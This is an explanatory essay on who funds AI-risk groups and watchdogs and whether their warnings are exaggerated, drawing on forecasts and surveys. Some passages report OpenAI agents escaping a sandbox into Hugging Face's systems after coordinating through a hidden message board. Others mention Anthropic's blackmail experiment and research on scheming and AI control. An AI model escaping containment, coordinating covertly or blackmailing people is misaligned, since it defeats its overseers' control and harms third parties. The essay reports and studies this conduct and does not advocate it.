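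Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers the billionaires talk about. This is the best reply to Sacks, and the Seismic Foundation's finding that the public ranked existential risk last among its concerns supports it. If donors had manufactured the distrust, the danger they care about most should have ranked higher. Donors could still have influenced officials and journalists, who are much fewer and easier to reach.

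Critics with quite different politics had made that narrower complaint two years earlier. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) found that Coefficient Giving, then Open Philanthropy, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, through a nonprofit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, objected that donors were deciding which danger got attention, and feared that a focus on speculative catastrophe would lead Congress to neglect bias, misinformation and lost privacy. She also thought the licensing rules that some of these experts favoured would protect the leading companies.

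Politico also found rare documentary evidence of how a donor chooses people, and it describes a mild selection effect. A document that Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022 described the fellowship as open to candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". It also said the programme valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect applicants to hold any particular worldview. Horizon's director said Horizon did not screen for belief in long-term risks, and the sentence about shared interests no longer appears on Horizon's page.

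*The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), published by the Foundation for Freedom Online, argues that AI companies commission evaluations, safety groups publicise alarming incidents, donors subsidise journalists who cover them, and the resulting fear creates demand for more evaluators. Evaluators do gain work when the public is frightened, but the foundation offers no case in which one of them changed a finding to produce that fear. The same argument would apply to fire inspectors, who also gain work after a fire. The foundation may have a similar incentive to find new dangers, since it campaigns against online censorship and presents AI safety as the successor to it.

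*How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Trump administration joined the attack on effective altruism as a source of AI "doom" that month, and that critics called this a distraction from the public's growing concern. Johnston, whose analysis traced much of the backlash to people with industry ties, concedes that the safety side also includes many well-funded groups and deserves scepticism.

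### The charge that donors buy silence

Some donors who worry about AI have also invested in it. Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021 and has attended its board meetings as an observer. Moskovitz joined the same round. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company's technical staff in January 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs a nonprofit that warns about AI, sees a risk that advocates have become too close to the companies. He is more credible on this than most because he refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

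Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally, according to a New York Times article quoted in Matrice Jacobine's *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026). Their spokesman would not name the nonprofit. On the day Anthropic went public, Moskovitz said that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing".

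Moskovitz promised in 2023 to put any return on the Anthropic investment into his philanthropy. If he keeps that promise after the transfer, he and Tuna gain nothing when Anthropic's shares rise, but the groups they fund may gain a good deal. Kevin Bass, a critic on X, claimed that more than $7 billion of Anthropic stock sits in Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, and that METR and the journalism programmes the foundation supports "cannot afford" to harm the company (Bass, 2026). He concluded that METR is on Anthropic's payroll.

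No public evidence supports the conclusion that donors' AI stock leads these groups to hold back. METR refuses money from AI companies, though its predecessor received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022. The stock would also give any single group only a weak motive to do so. Suppose a foundation holds only Anthropic shares, pays out a fixed percentage of their value each year, and gives one group $4 million of that. If the group publishes a report that lowers the share price by 1%, its grant falls by about $40,000, and few reports would move the price at all.

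The group would lose far more if the donor resented the report and cancelled the grant. The risk therefore depends on how donors react to criticism of companies they have backed, and the size of their holdings is a poor guide to that. Moskovitz's public rebuke of Anthropic suggests that he would tolerate a good deal of criticism. Program officers with friends and former colleagues at the company might tolerate less, and outsiders would rarely hear about it.

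### Redwood Research and OpenAI's runaway agents

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a *sandbox*, a closed computing environment, and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents had coordinated beforehand through a hidden message board. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, and two METR researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*.

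Coefficient Giving had awarded Redwood $36,566,000 the previous November for research on controlling AI systems and on models that only pretend to share their developers' goals. Redwood's assets had fallen from $12 million to $6.5 million over the two years before the grant, so for much of that time the group must have been very aware of its main donor. The grant was about twelve times what Redwood spent in 2024, so the group had enough money for years by the time it entered OpenAI's offices.

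If Moskovitz's investments influenced Redwood at all, they should have made it harsher on OpenAI, because he held shares in Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival. Open Philanthropy had also given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, but that was a grant for safety work, and Moskovitz has since fallen out with the company's leaders. However, OpenAI decided which investigators to let in and could decline to invite them again, which might have made Redwood gentler.

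The findings embarrassed OpenAI, which is slight evidence that Redwood did not hold back. But OpenAI could hardly have kept the incident quiet, because its agents had already attacked another company. The case also doesn't show how Redwood would treat a company whose shares its donor had held. Finding out would require comparing this investigation with one that Redwood carried out at Anthropic under similar terms.

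Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, defended the arrangement. He told Semafor that philanthropy can move faster than government, and said of the AI companies that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". He also said that the government AI institutes in the United States and Britain have struggled to keep their staff. Redwood's six days at OpenAI are decent evidence for his point about speed, since few people outside the companies have the skills for such work and somebody has to pay them.

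### What the flotation changed

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, a pledge worth $112 billion at the offer price. Before the sale, *Who Funds the Watchdogs* had estimated the pledge at $37.8 billion. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, and its 5,300 employees own shares, which many will be able to sell or give away next spring.

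Until the flotation, this money was mostly projected. Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, estimated in May that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees had a combined $370 billion or so for philanthropy, and that paying out 10% a year would add $37 billion to annual giving. TNW pointed out that Berger's forecast of roughly $40 billion seems to restate that estimate. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe".

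Most of the money will probably go elsewhere, since charities working on global poverty and animal welfare are also seeking money from the new donors. But even a small share would be large for this field. If the co-founders each year gave away 10% of $112 billion, and a tenth of that went to AI risk, groups would receive about $1.1 billion a year, roughly what Coefficient Giving expected to commit in 2026.

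Anthropic's flotation may make the field less dependent on one main donor but more dependent on one company. Thousands of employees would make their own decisions about giving, but all their money would come from Anthropic. When employees give shares to charity, the company matches the gift with shares of its own, so a watchdog that accepted one would also be taking company money, and might hold stock in a business it assesses. Groups that refuse gifts from employees, as METR does at the leading companies, will be turning down more money from next spring.

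TNW also noted that budgets for checking AI companies will now rise and fall with the companies' share prices. If the price collapsed because an AI system had done serious harm, watchdogs would have less money just when the public most needed them. A collapse for an unrelated reason would also cut their funding. Something similar happened on a smaller scale when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, which removed about $32 million a year in AI safety grants and left the surviving groups relying more heavily on Open Philanthropy.

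### Did the views come before the money?

Alexander argues that AI company leaders were worried about AI before they had companies. He cites a 62-page debate from October 2013 in which Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, discussed the danger of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning about it. Amodei did not work in technology at the time. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared a race in which companies let safety slide. These statements are weak evidence about grantees, but Amodei is about to become one of the world's largest donors and will presumably look for groups that share his fears.

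Berger is a more awkward example for the defenders. He joined Coefficient Giving's predecessor more than a decade ago to work on global health and was sceptical of its interest in AI. He now leads the organisation and thinks its early bets on AI have turned out well. The evidence may have persuaded him, since AI improved enormously in those years, but spending years among colleagues who took the danger seriously may also have influenced him. Outsiders cannot separate the two influences, either for him or for any grantee whose worries have grown since 2015.

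Alexander also asks whether experts with nothing to gain say the same things. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers who had presented at major conferences, most of them academics with no company ties. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. About 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, left Google in 2023 to warn the public, and he put the chance of catastrophe between 10% and 50%. Yann LeCun, who shared the prize and runs an AI company worth $3 billion, is not worried.

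The survey is the strongest evidence against the claim that donors invented the fear. Researchers who answered it did not need a grant from Moskovitz, and most would have gained nothing by sounding worried. They are not wholly independent, though, because they read articles and attend talks that donors helped pay for. Some experts also join donor-funded groups later. Yoshua Bengio, the third winner of that prize, is now co-president of LawZero, a nonprofit AI laboratory that philanthropists helped to launch. He began campaigning in 2023, two years before it opened, so its funding can't explain his change of mind.

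### Do grantees criticise the donors' companies?

SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk, is the clearest test of whether large donors lead groups to hold back. Its main funder is Tallinn, and an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board and comments on the rating method. Yet it has downgraded Anthropic three times, from 2.2 out of 5 to the equivalent of 1.7. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found SaferAI's critiques specific and its method public.

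Anthropic still comes first among the twelve companies SaferAI rates. That ranking may be correct, but it also helps Anthropic, which can tell customers it leads the industry whatever its score. A donor's company therefore gains nothing from lenient scores if its rivals get them too, and loses little from severe ones as long as it stays first. The downgrades alone can't show whether the ratings are biased, so researchers should ask raters with no ties to any of the companies to apply SaferAI's 65 criteria again and see whether the order changes.

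Safety writers also criticise Anthropic freely. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the company's safety culture relatively strong but inadequate, and judges that its leaked draft of an AI law was not clearly better than no law. The same post has a section on METR questioning the methodology of a risk report. These examples are public, so they can't show what other groups chose not to write.

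### Money against regulation

People who think the danger is exaggerated can also find rich donors. Leading the Future, a *super PAC* that opposes most state regulation of AI, began in 2025 with more than $100 million. A super PAC is an American political committee that can spend unlimited money on elections if it names its donors and does not coordinate with candidates. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each, and Greg Brockman and his wife gave another $25 million.

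AI-focused super PACs that favour regulation had spent $44.4 million on the midterm elections by 6 November, against $27.9 million for those on the industry's side (Gage 2026, *The AI Factions*). For most of 2026, the industry's side had looked likely to have far more to spend. Leading the Future received no new donations between July and September (Hashim and Irwin 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI employees objected. The committee lost all three competitive races it entered in the general election, though Gage warns that a strong year for Democrats makes the effect of anyone's money hard to isolate.

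Some people give money to support AI regulation because others are spending to oppose it. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, told Curi (*AI safety money floods into political races*, 2026) that he began giving after he saw Leading the Future raise its first funds, because he feared that politicians would feel unable to speak about AI. Other donors gave Curi similar reasons. They were trying to stop a richer opponent from silencing warnings about AI more than they were paying for frightening ones.

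Much of the $44.4 million was unrelated to extinction. Gage distinguishes Public First from groups she calls AI populists. Public First is a network that wants binding rules for advanced AI and received $40 million from Anthropic. Tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors fund the populists, whose complaint is about who controls AI. Voters also opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Effective altruist donors did not need to create that opposition, and Sacks's theory does not obviously explain it.

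The balance may be different in research. Leading the Future and its allies pay for advertisements and influencers, while Coefficient Giving funds laboratories and think tanks. A scholar who concluded that catastrophe was very unlikely could presumably find work at a company or a university, but might have trouble finding a foundation willing to support an institute for ten years. If so, large donors create a selection effect by making it easier to spend a career studying the danger than arguing that it is small.

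### Donors who do not give their names

Neither side fully discloses its funding. Several AI groups are 501(c)(4)s, a type of American nonprofit that may campaign on issues without naming its donors.

| Group | Position | Money reported | Gap in disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Against most state regulation | More than $100 million at launch | Sent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies |
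| Build American AI | The same, as its affiliate | A $10 million campaign | Need not name its other donors |
| Innovation Council Action | Against regulation | Pledged $100 million, with no sign that it spent it | Need not name donors |
| Public First Action | For regulation | $40 million from Anthropic | At least $5.5 million from unnamed donors passed to super PACs |

Public First Action campaigns for transparency from AI companies. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* found that it was the only group of its type then passing money to super PACs. By then, Anthropic had given it $20 million and barred it from using the money to influence federal elections, so at least $5.5 million that reached the super PACs must have come from other donors. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who gave $500,000 openly, said the arrangement "seems pretty standard".

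The opposing side also has secrets. Leading the Future named its donors, but *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traced its spending through election records to the Delaware companies. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports a watchdog's allegation that routing money this way breaks disclosure rules. *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm* (Hashim, 2026) found from a Utah filing that two of Innovation Council Action's three directors are senior executives at Craft Ventures, the investment firm Sacks founded. Craft said it neither donates to the group nor takes part in it, and that its employees may sit on boards in a personal capacity. The filing is at least awkward for Sacks, who accuses others of running a network of hidden influence.

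OpenAI has tried to find out who pays its critics. In 2025, during its legal fight with Elon Musk, it subpoenaed several nonprofits that had opposed its restructuring plans, including Encode and Johnston's group, The Midas Project. OpenAI suspected that Musk, who owns a rival company, was behind some of the criticism. Both groups denied taking his money. A company may reasonably want to know whether a competitor is paying its critics, but a subpoena is expensive for a small group even if it finds nothing, and it gives donors who have done nothing wrong a reason to stay anonymous.

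### Paid reporters and a United Nations panel

Bass and the Foundation for Freedom Online both complain about donor-funded journalism, mainly the Tarbell Center, a nonprofit that supports reporters who cover AI. According to Bass, these reporters' work has appeared in Time, Science and The Verge. Readers may not realise that a donor who worries about AI helped pay for the article. The usual defence is that editors still decide what to print. This limits how much any one reporter can exaggerate, but not how many reporters cover the subject.

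Transformer, a newsletter the Tarbell Center publishes, shows both how independent and how influential such journalism can be. It attacked Public First Action for hiding its donors, although the two share many sympathies and probably some supporters. Its reporting on Brockman's political gifts also reportedly helped stir up the employees whose objections led him to withdraw $25 million, which cut the funds of its own donors' opponents. The reporting may have been entirely accurate, and an industry-funded newsletter could have done the same to the other side, but a donor choosing what to fund would certainly notice the result.

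*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in September that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations advisory body, had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies the panel had assessed. The panel has 40 members from universities, companies, governments and civil society, and Bengio is one of its two chairs, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members*. Some ties are almost unavoidable because so few donors have paid for research on the risks of advanced AI that a panel with no links to any of them would have to leave out many of the people who know the subject.

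Such ties do not show whether a member would favor a severe report or a mild one. A donor who once backed Anthropic and now wants it to slow down might welcome either. Governments may influence the panel more than these ties do. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* objects that neither the report nor the panel's founding documents address independence from industry or from states. Member states appointed the panel from the Secretary-General's shortlist, and it must report in time for their meetings on AI. Several of those governments want their companies to lead the industry and would have little interest in a warning to stop.

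## Have AI risk groups in fact exaggerated?

Knowing who funds a group shows only that money could have shaped its warnings. Finding out whether the warnings are exaggerated requires comparing them with evidence. This is now possible for many claims about AI, including predictions of how fast it would improve, reports of what experts believe and descriptions of how models behave in tests. Nobody can yet do this for the warning critics most often call exaggerated, that AI may cause human extinction.

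### Predictions with dates

Sceptics have a worse record on the speed of AI progress than the people they accused of hype. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. *Superforecasters*, the people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events, expected far too little progress, and so did the public. AI researchers also expected too little, but their forecasts were closer. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

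Todd had a stake in the result, because he had argued in March 2025 that AI might match human abilities by 2030. But he also published his forecasting errors. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but the best score reached 94% by September. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on economic output or employment, so a group that predicted mass unemployment by 2026 would have been wrong.

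The best test of a risk group's claims is *AI 2027*, a detailed story of the next few years that Kokotajlo's nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, published in April 2025. In the story, AI takes over coding and then becomes superintelligent within a single year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the story's predictions for 2025 with what happened. Todd makes the comparison for September 2026.

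| Item | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A $500 billion valuation for the leading AI company | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Largest AI company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Passage from fully automated coding to superintelligence | During 2027 | Not yet due; the authors' revised projection runs from mid-2028 to mid-2030 |

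Overall, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Averaging every prediction equally had given 75% from the beginning, but they thought 65% was the better guide and put it in their summary.

They also admitted an error in a graph they published, which showed AI's ability to complete long coding tasks rising faster than their own model implied. Real progress has kept up with the model but has run at only two-thirds of the pace on the graph. The graph therefore exaggerated how alarming the evidence was, though apparently by accident.

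It is harder to judge whether the title "AI 2027" exaggerates. According to Todd, the scenario described the single course of events its authors thought most likely, which was earlier than their median forecast. In January 2026 Kokotajlo's own forecast gave a 10% chance of superintelligence by 2027 and a 10% chance that it would not arrive until after 2195. Few people who know only the title would guess that the range was so wide.

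Other forecasters made some of the same mistakes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a 2025 survey by the AI Digest, whose respondents also overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. They expected a score of 88% by the end of the year, and the best was 81%. People who worry about AI can also underestimate its progress. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reviews ten predictions about what AI would not manage that year. One was that it would not play a Pokémon game as well as a typical ten-year-old, but in June Anthropic's model Fable finished one in about 50 hours.

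These forecasts are a favourable sample, because groups that publish dated figures invite people to check them. Many campaign warnings contain neither a figure nor a date.

### Why fast progress does not settle extinction

For AI to cause extinction, it has to become much more capable than people and pursue aims that its developers did not intend. People then have to fail to notice or stop it, and the result has to kill everyone. Fast progress makes powerful AI more likely and leaves less time to prepare for it, but it is much weaker evidence about whether developers can control such a system.

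The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares predictions that 169 experts and superforecasters made in 2022 with the outcomes of 38 events. Like Todd's forecasters, both groups had expected too little from AI. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of the gold-medal result it achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. But the correlations between short-run accuracy and worry about extinction were all close to zero. Todd's results are therefore a good reason to take risk groups more seriously on the speed of progress, but not to accept their estimates of extinction.

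A newer panel estimated how the risk varies with the speed of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports answers from May and June 2026 on the chance that, by 2100, AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years. The median expert put it at 2% if AI progresses slowly and at 10% if, by 2030, AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work. An expert who became certain of rapid progress might therefore raise the estimate fivefold and still be far below the figures that some campaigners give. Disagreement about whether AI can be controlled must account for the rest of the gap.

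The public thought smaller AI disasters were less likely than the experts did. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The public's figure was 35%. If donors had frightened the public beyond what the evidence supports, we would expect the public's figure to be higher than the experts'. However, these answers predate the alarm over Coxon's resignation.

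### The groups' numbers and the researchers' numbers

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI dangers, lists well-known people's estimates of the chance of disaster. Some are for extinction and others for any permanent loss of human control. The table shows three of the estimates alongside survey results.

| Who | What they estimated | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Catastrophe from AI | Over 95% |
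| Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety | Catastrophe from AI | Over 80% |
| 59 leaders and thinkers in the field, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | Median 25% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is rapid | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | Median 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment through AI | Median 5% |
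| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is slow | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | Median 2% |
| Yann LeCun | Catastrophe from AI | Under 0.01% |

An estimate well above the researchers' median may be sincere rather than exaggerated. Yudkowsky has argued for his view for many years and presumably believes it. The 59 leaders gave their answers before a private conference on threats to humanity's survival, which people who think the danger is tiny seldom attend, so selection could have produced the high estimates without anybody inflating a number. But the best-known voices are far more pessimistic than the typical leader in their own field, so a newspaper that quotes Yudkowsky as the voice of AI safety gives its readers a false idea of the field.

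The researchers' 5% comes from a survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The survey is part of a series that began in 2016, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report that the median answer was 5% but the mean was 16.2%, because a minority of very high answers pulls up the average. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives only a mean, 14.4%, for the next 100 years, and labels it "extinction risk". Choosing the mean is sensationalism, because it is accurate but gives an inflated idea of what a typical researcher thinks. The label is an exaggeration, because the survey's questions also covered disempowerment.

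A claim about expert agreement raises a similar problem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, begins its case by claiming "a broad consensus in the field" that catastrophic outcomes from misaligned AI are a significant threat. Part of its evidence is that 38% of surveyed researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. That is a minority, and their estimate was conditional on AI reaching that level. In the 2024 survey that Alexander cites, more than half saw at least a 10% chance of such an outcome, so opinion may have moved towards the claim.

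Whether it is fair to speak of a "consensus" depends on which claim researchers are said to agree on. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, and 42% agreed that human-level AI was too far away to be worth worrying about. Many experts evidently think both that the risks deserve researchers' concern and that people exaggerate them.

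Field found that the least worried experts knew the least about the arguments. About 63% had at most heard of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek similar things, such as self-preservation. Knowing the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to read them. Field did the survey while on an AI safety fellowship, and some respondents were fellows of the same programme. Only about one in ten of the people he emailed replied. These factors would tend to raise the measured level of concern, so the 43% who called the risks overstated may be too low a figure for researchers in general.

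### An argument over wording

A survey by researchers at University College London (UCL) seems to contradict the AI Impacts survey, but it asked a very different question. In mid-2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked 4,260 researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the written answers concerned existential risk, compared with 5.1% for hype. Malicious use came first at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs.

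Karanam, a member of the team, concedes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI. Adding the answers about alignment and control, superintelligent systems, unspecified safety fears and disempowerment to those about existential risk brings the total to at most 12%, which is still a small share.

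The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher who sees a 5% chance of extinction and a near-certainty of mass misinformation could reasonably name misinformation as the main worry. Asking for a single worry makes an unlikely disaster look unimportant, while asking for its probability makes it look as if everybody is discussing it. Researchers could put both questions to the same people to find out how much of the difference comes from the wording.

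O'Donovan and colleagues nonetheless treat their result as a corrective to the field of AI safety, and they criticise AI Impacts directly. They describe it as focused on existential risk and say that asking researchers for a probability hides how varied and uncertain their views are. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who responded to the AI Impacts survey, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he regretted taking part. He objected that the questions specified neither how extinction would happen nor what the imagined AI could do, and that this vagueness draws attention away from urgent problems.

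Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that it matters whether most researchers think existential risk is a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. In her FAQ she adds that critics have misunderstood the method, perhaps partly because the write-up of the 2022 survey was terse. Her reply to Scientific American makes a persuasive case for asking the question but doesn't address van Erven's complaint about how it was asked. A vague question lets each respondent imagine a different disaster. The vagueness could raise the estimates, but it could also lower them, because someone who can't picture how a disaster would happen may give a lower figure.

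The academics who criticise AI Impacts favour treating AI as a "normal" technology, and their headline figure of 3% suits that view, just as the mean of 16.2% suits campaigners for a pause.

### Chimpanzees and scheming

Some warnings depend on experiments instead of opinions. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, July 2025), by twelve researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute, criticises the research on *scheming*, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The paper compares this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. The ape researchers were too quick to see human traits in the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and description, and had no strong theory of what they were looking for. Summerfield and colleagues urge those who study scheming to avoid the same mistakes. They work for a government body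 that tests AI models for danger, so they had little to gain by playing down that danger.

Their criticisms apply unevenly to Anthropic's blackmail experiment. The researchers ran the scenario many times and published the rates, so they did not rely on an anecdote. The criticism about theory is harder to answer, because a high rate in such a restricted set-up is a poor guide to ordinary use. The attribution of human traits came mostly from retellings of the story, most obviously in the word "murder" in the title of Spartz's video.

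A defender of such experiments could say that one well-documented case of a model deceiving its developers is enough to prove that this can happen. But a campaigner goes too far in using that case to suggest how often it will happen.

Events since then have made the danger look more real, but the earlier studies are still flawed. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems certainly coordinated covertly. Whether they were scheming depends on whether they had goals of their own or were pursuing an assigned task recklessly. Without a good theory of scheming, researchers will struggle to tell the difference, and a group that wants to alarm people can call either one scheming.

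### The message that moves people least

If groups chose their warnings to rouse the public, they would probably not lead with extinction. In a randomised trial dated March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act. Environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest. The scores are relative to each other and are not percentages of people. More than a quarter of the participants later signed a real petition for AI regulation.

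Social Change Lab's founder worked extensively with the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion, and the lab's recent donors include the Climate Emergency Fund, according to its funding request on Manifund. A finding that environmental harm moves people most would suit both groups. But the researchers registered their plan in advance, which limits how far they could steer the analysis, and an American test also ranked extinction at the bottom.

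In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages on six themes with 1,063 Americans, who repeatedly chose the most and least compelling messages from sets of four. Messages about jobs ranked first, those about children second, and those about existential risk last. Most of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation or an agency that ran the test with it. The themes did not include the environment, so the result can't confirm the top of the British ranking. People may also find a message compelling without acting on it.

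Campaigns show a similar contrast. PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, while a petition in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. The comparison is loose because signing a petition takes less effort than marching.

Groups that lead with extinction keep using a message that loses them support, which suggests that some of them are sincere. But large donors care about extinction, so the message may bring in grants even if it doesn't win over the public. It may also work better on politicians. ControlAI's team of three used warnings about extinction to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians of different parties to publicly back AI safety measures.

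Video channels have another reason to use the message, because people can watch a frightening film, such as the retitled blackmail video, even if they wouldn't sign anything. A low score for willingness to act is therefore a poor guide to what earns money for a channel that depends on its audience for revenue. Most groups also settled on their message before any of these tests existed. If groups that rely on small donors now switched to warning about jobs and data centres while those with large donors kept warning about extinction, that would suggest that funding shapes the message.

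In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about AI's immediate harms. This is evidence against the complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from bias or misinformation. The experiments didn't test Raji's narrower worry that donors were distracting Congress, whose attention is far more limited.

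Kestin and Soares also found a shift in opinion, in an audience that had largely made up its mind. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. In March 2026 he spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, put counterarguments to him on stage. Of the roughly 180 people who came, 89 completed surveys both before and after. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

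That 20-point jump overstates the change, because the survey offered broad ranges of probability and the median could only move in large steps. The average rose by about six points, and most people did not change their answer. Among those who had known little about the subject, 60% became more worried and none became less worried. Of the ten self-described experts, two became less worried and none became more worried.

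The audience was self-selected, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates. The question also asked people to assume that companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", which AI Impacts had not done. A group that quoted the 70% figure beside the researchers' 5% would mislead people badly. It could also mislead itself, because the people who come to such talks are probably the ones who donate, and their enthusiasm isn't evidence that other people feel the same way.

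### Jobs, children and water

Trippenbach and colleagues advise campaigners to talk less about extinction and more about harms that people can picture in their own lives. They think people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and have no personal experience to connect with a runaway machine. They draw on a June 2025 Seismic Foundation survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Of those surveyed, 60% worried about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Among parents, 69% worried that a child might form a romantic relationship with an AI.

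They still aim to reduce catastrophic risks, and they want everyday worries to create "policy demand" for rules that would also limit those risks. A group can follow this advice without lying, but its supporters may not realise that the people running the campaign care most about catastrophic risks. A critic who found out could fairly call this a hidden agenda, and the group would lose some of the credibility it needs with officials.

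The advice also carries a more direct risk of sensationalism. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend vivid stories of harms that have already happened "regardless of how common they may be", because people judge a danger by how easily an example comes to mind. The missing-children campaigners of the 1980s used the same method. A group can legitimately cite a child's death when demanding safer chatbots, but it is misleading to mention the death alongside the millions of teenagers who use chatbots and leave parents to guess the risk.

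Environmental harm is probably the most tempting issue for these groups, because it scored highest in the British trial. In the UCL survey, only 1.4% of researchers' answers named the use of energy, water and other resources as the main worry, and 1.3% named damage to the environment, which together is slightly less than the share for existential risk. A group that switched its focus from extinction to water use would therefore gain public support without moving closer to what most researchers worry about. The survey is weak evidence on water itself, because AI researchers are not hydrologists and they answered before much of the recent data centre construction.

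A data centre can strain the wells of a dry county while using a very small share of the nation's water. A campaigner who presents that local strain as a national one would be framing the problem wrongly, and local opponents with high water bills would have little reason to correct the mistake.

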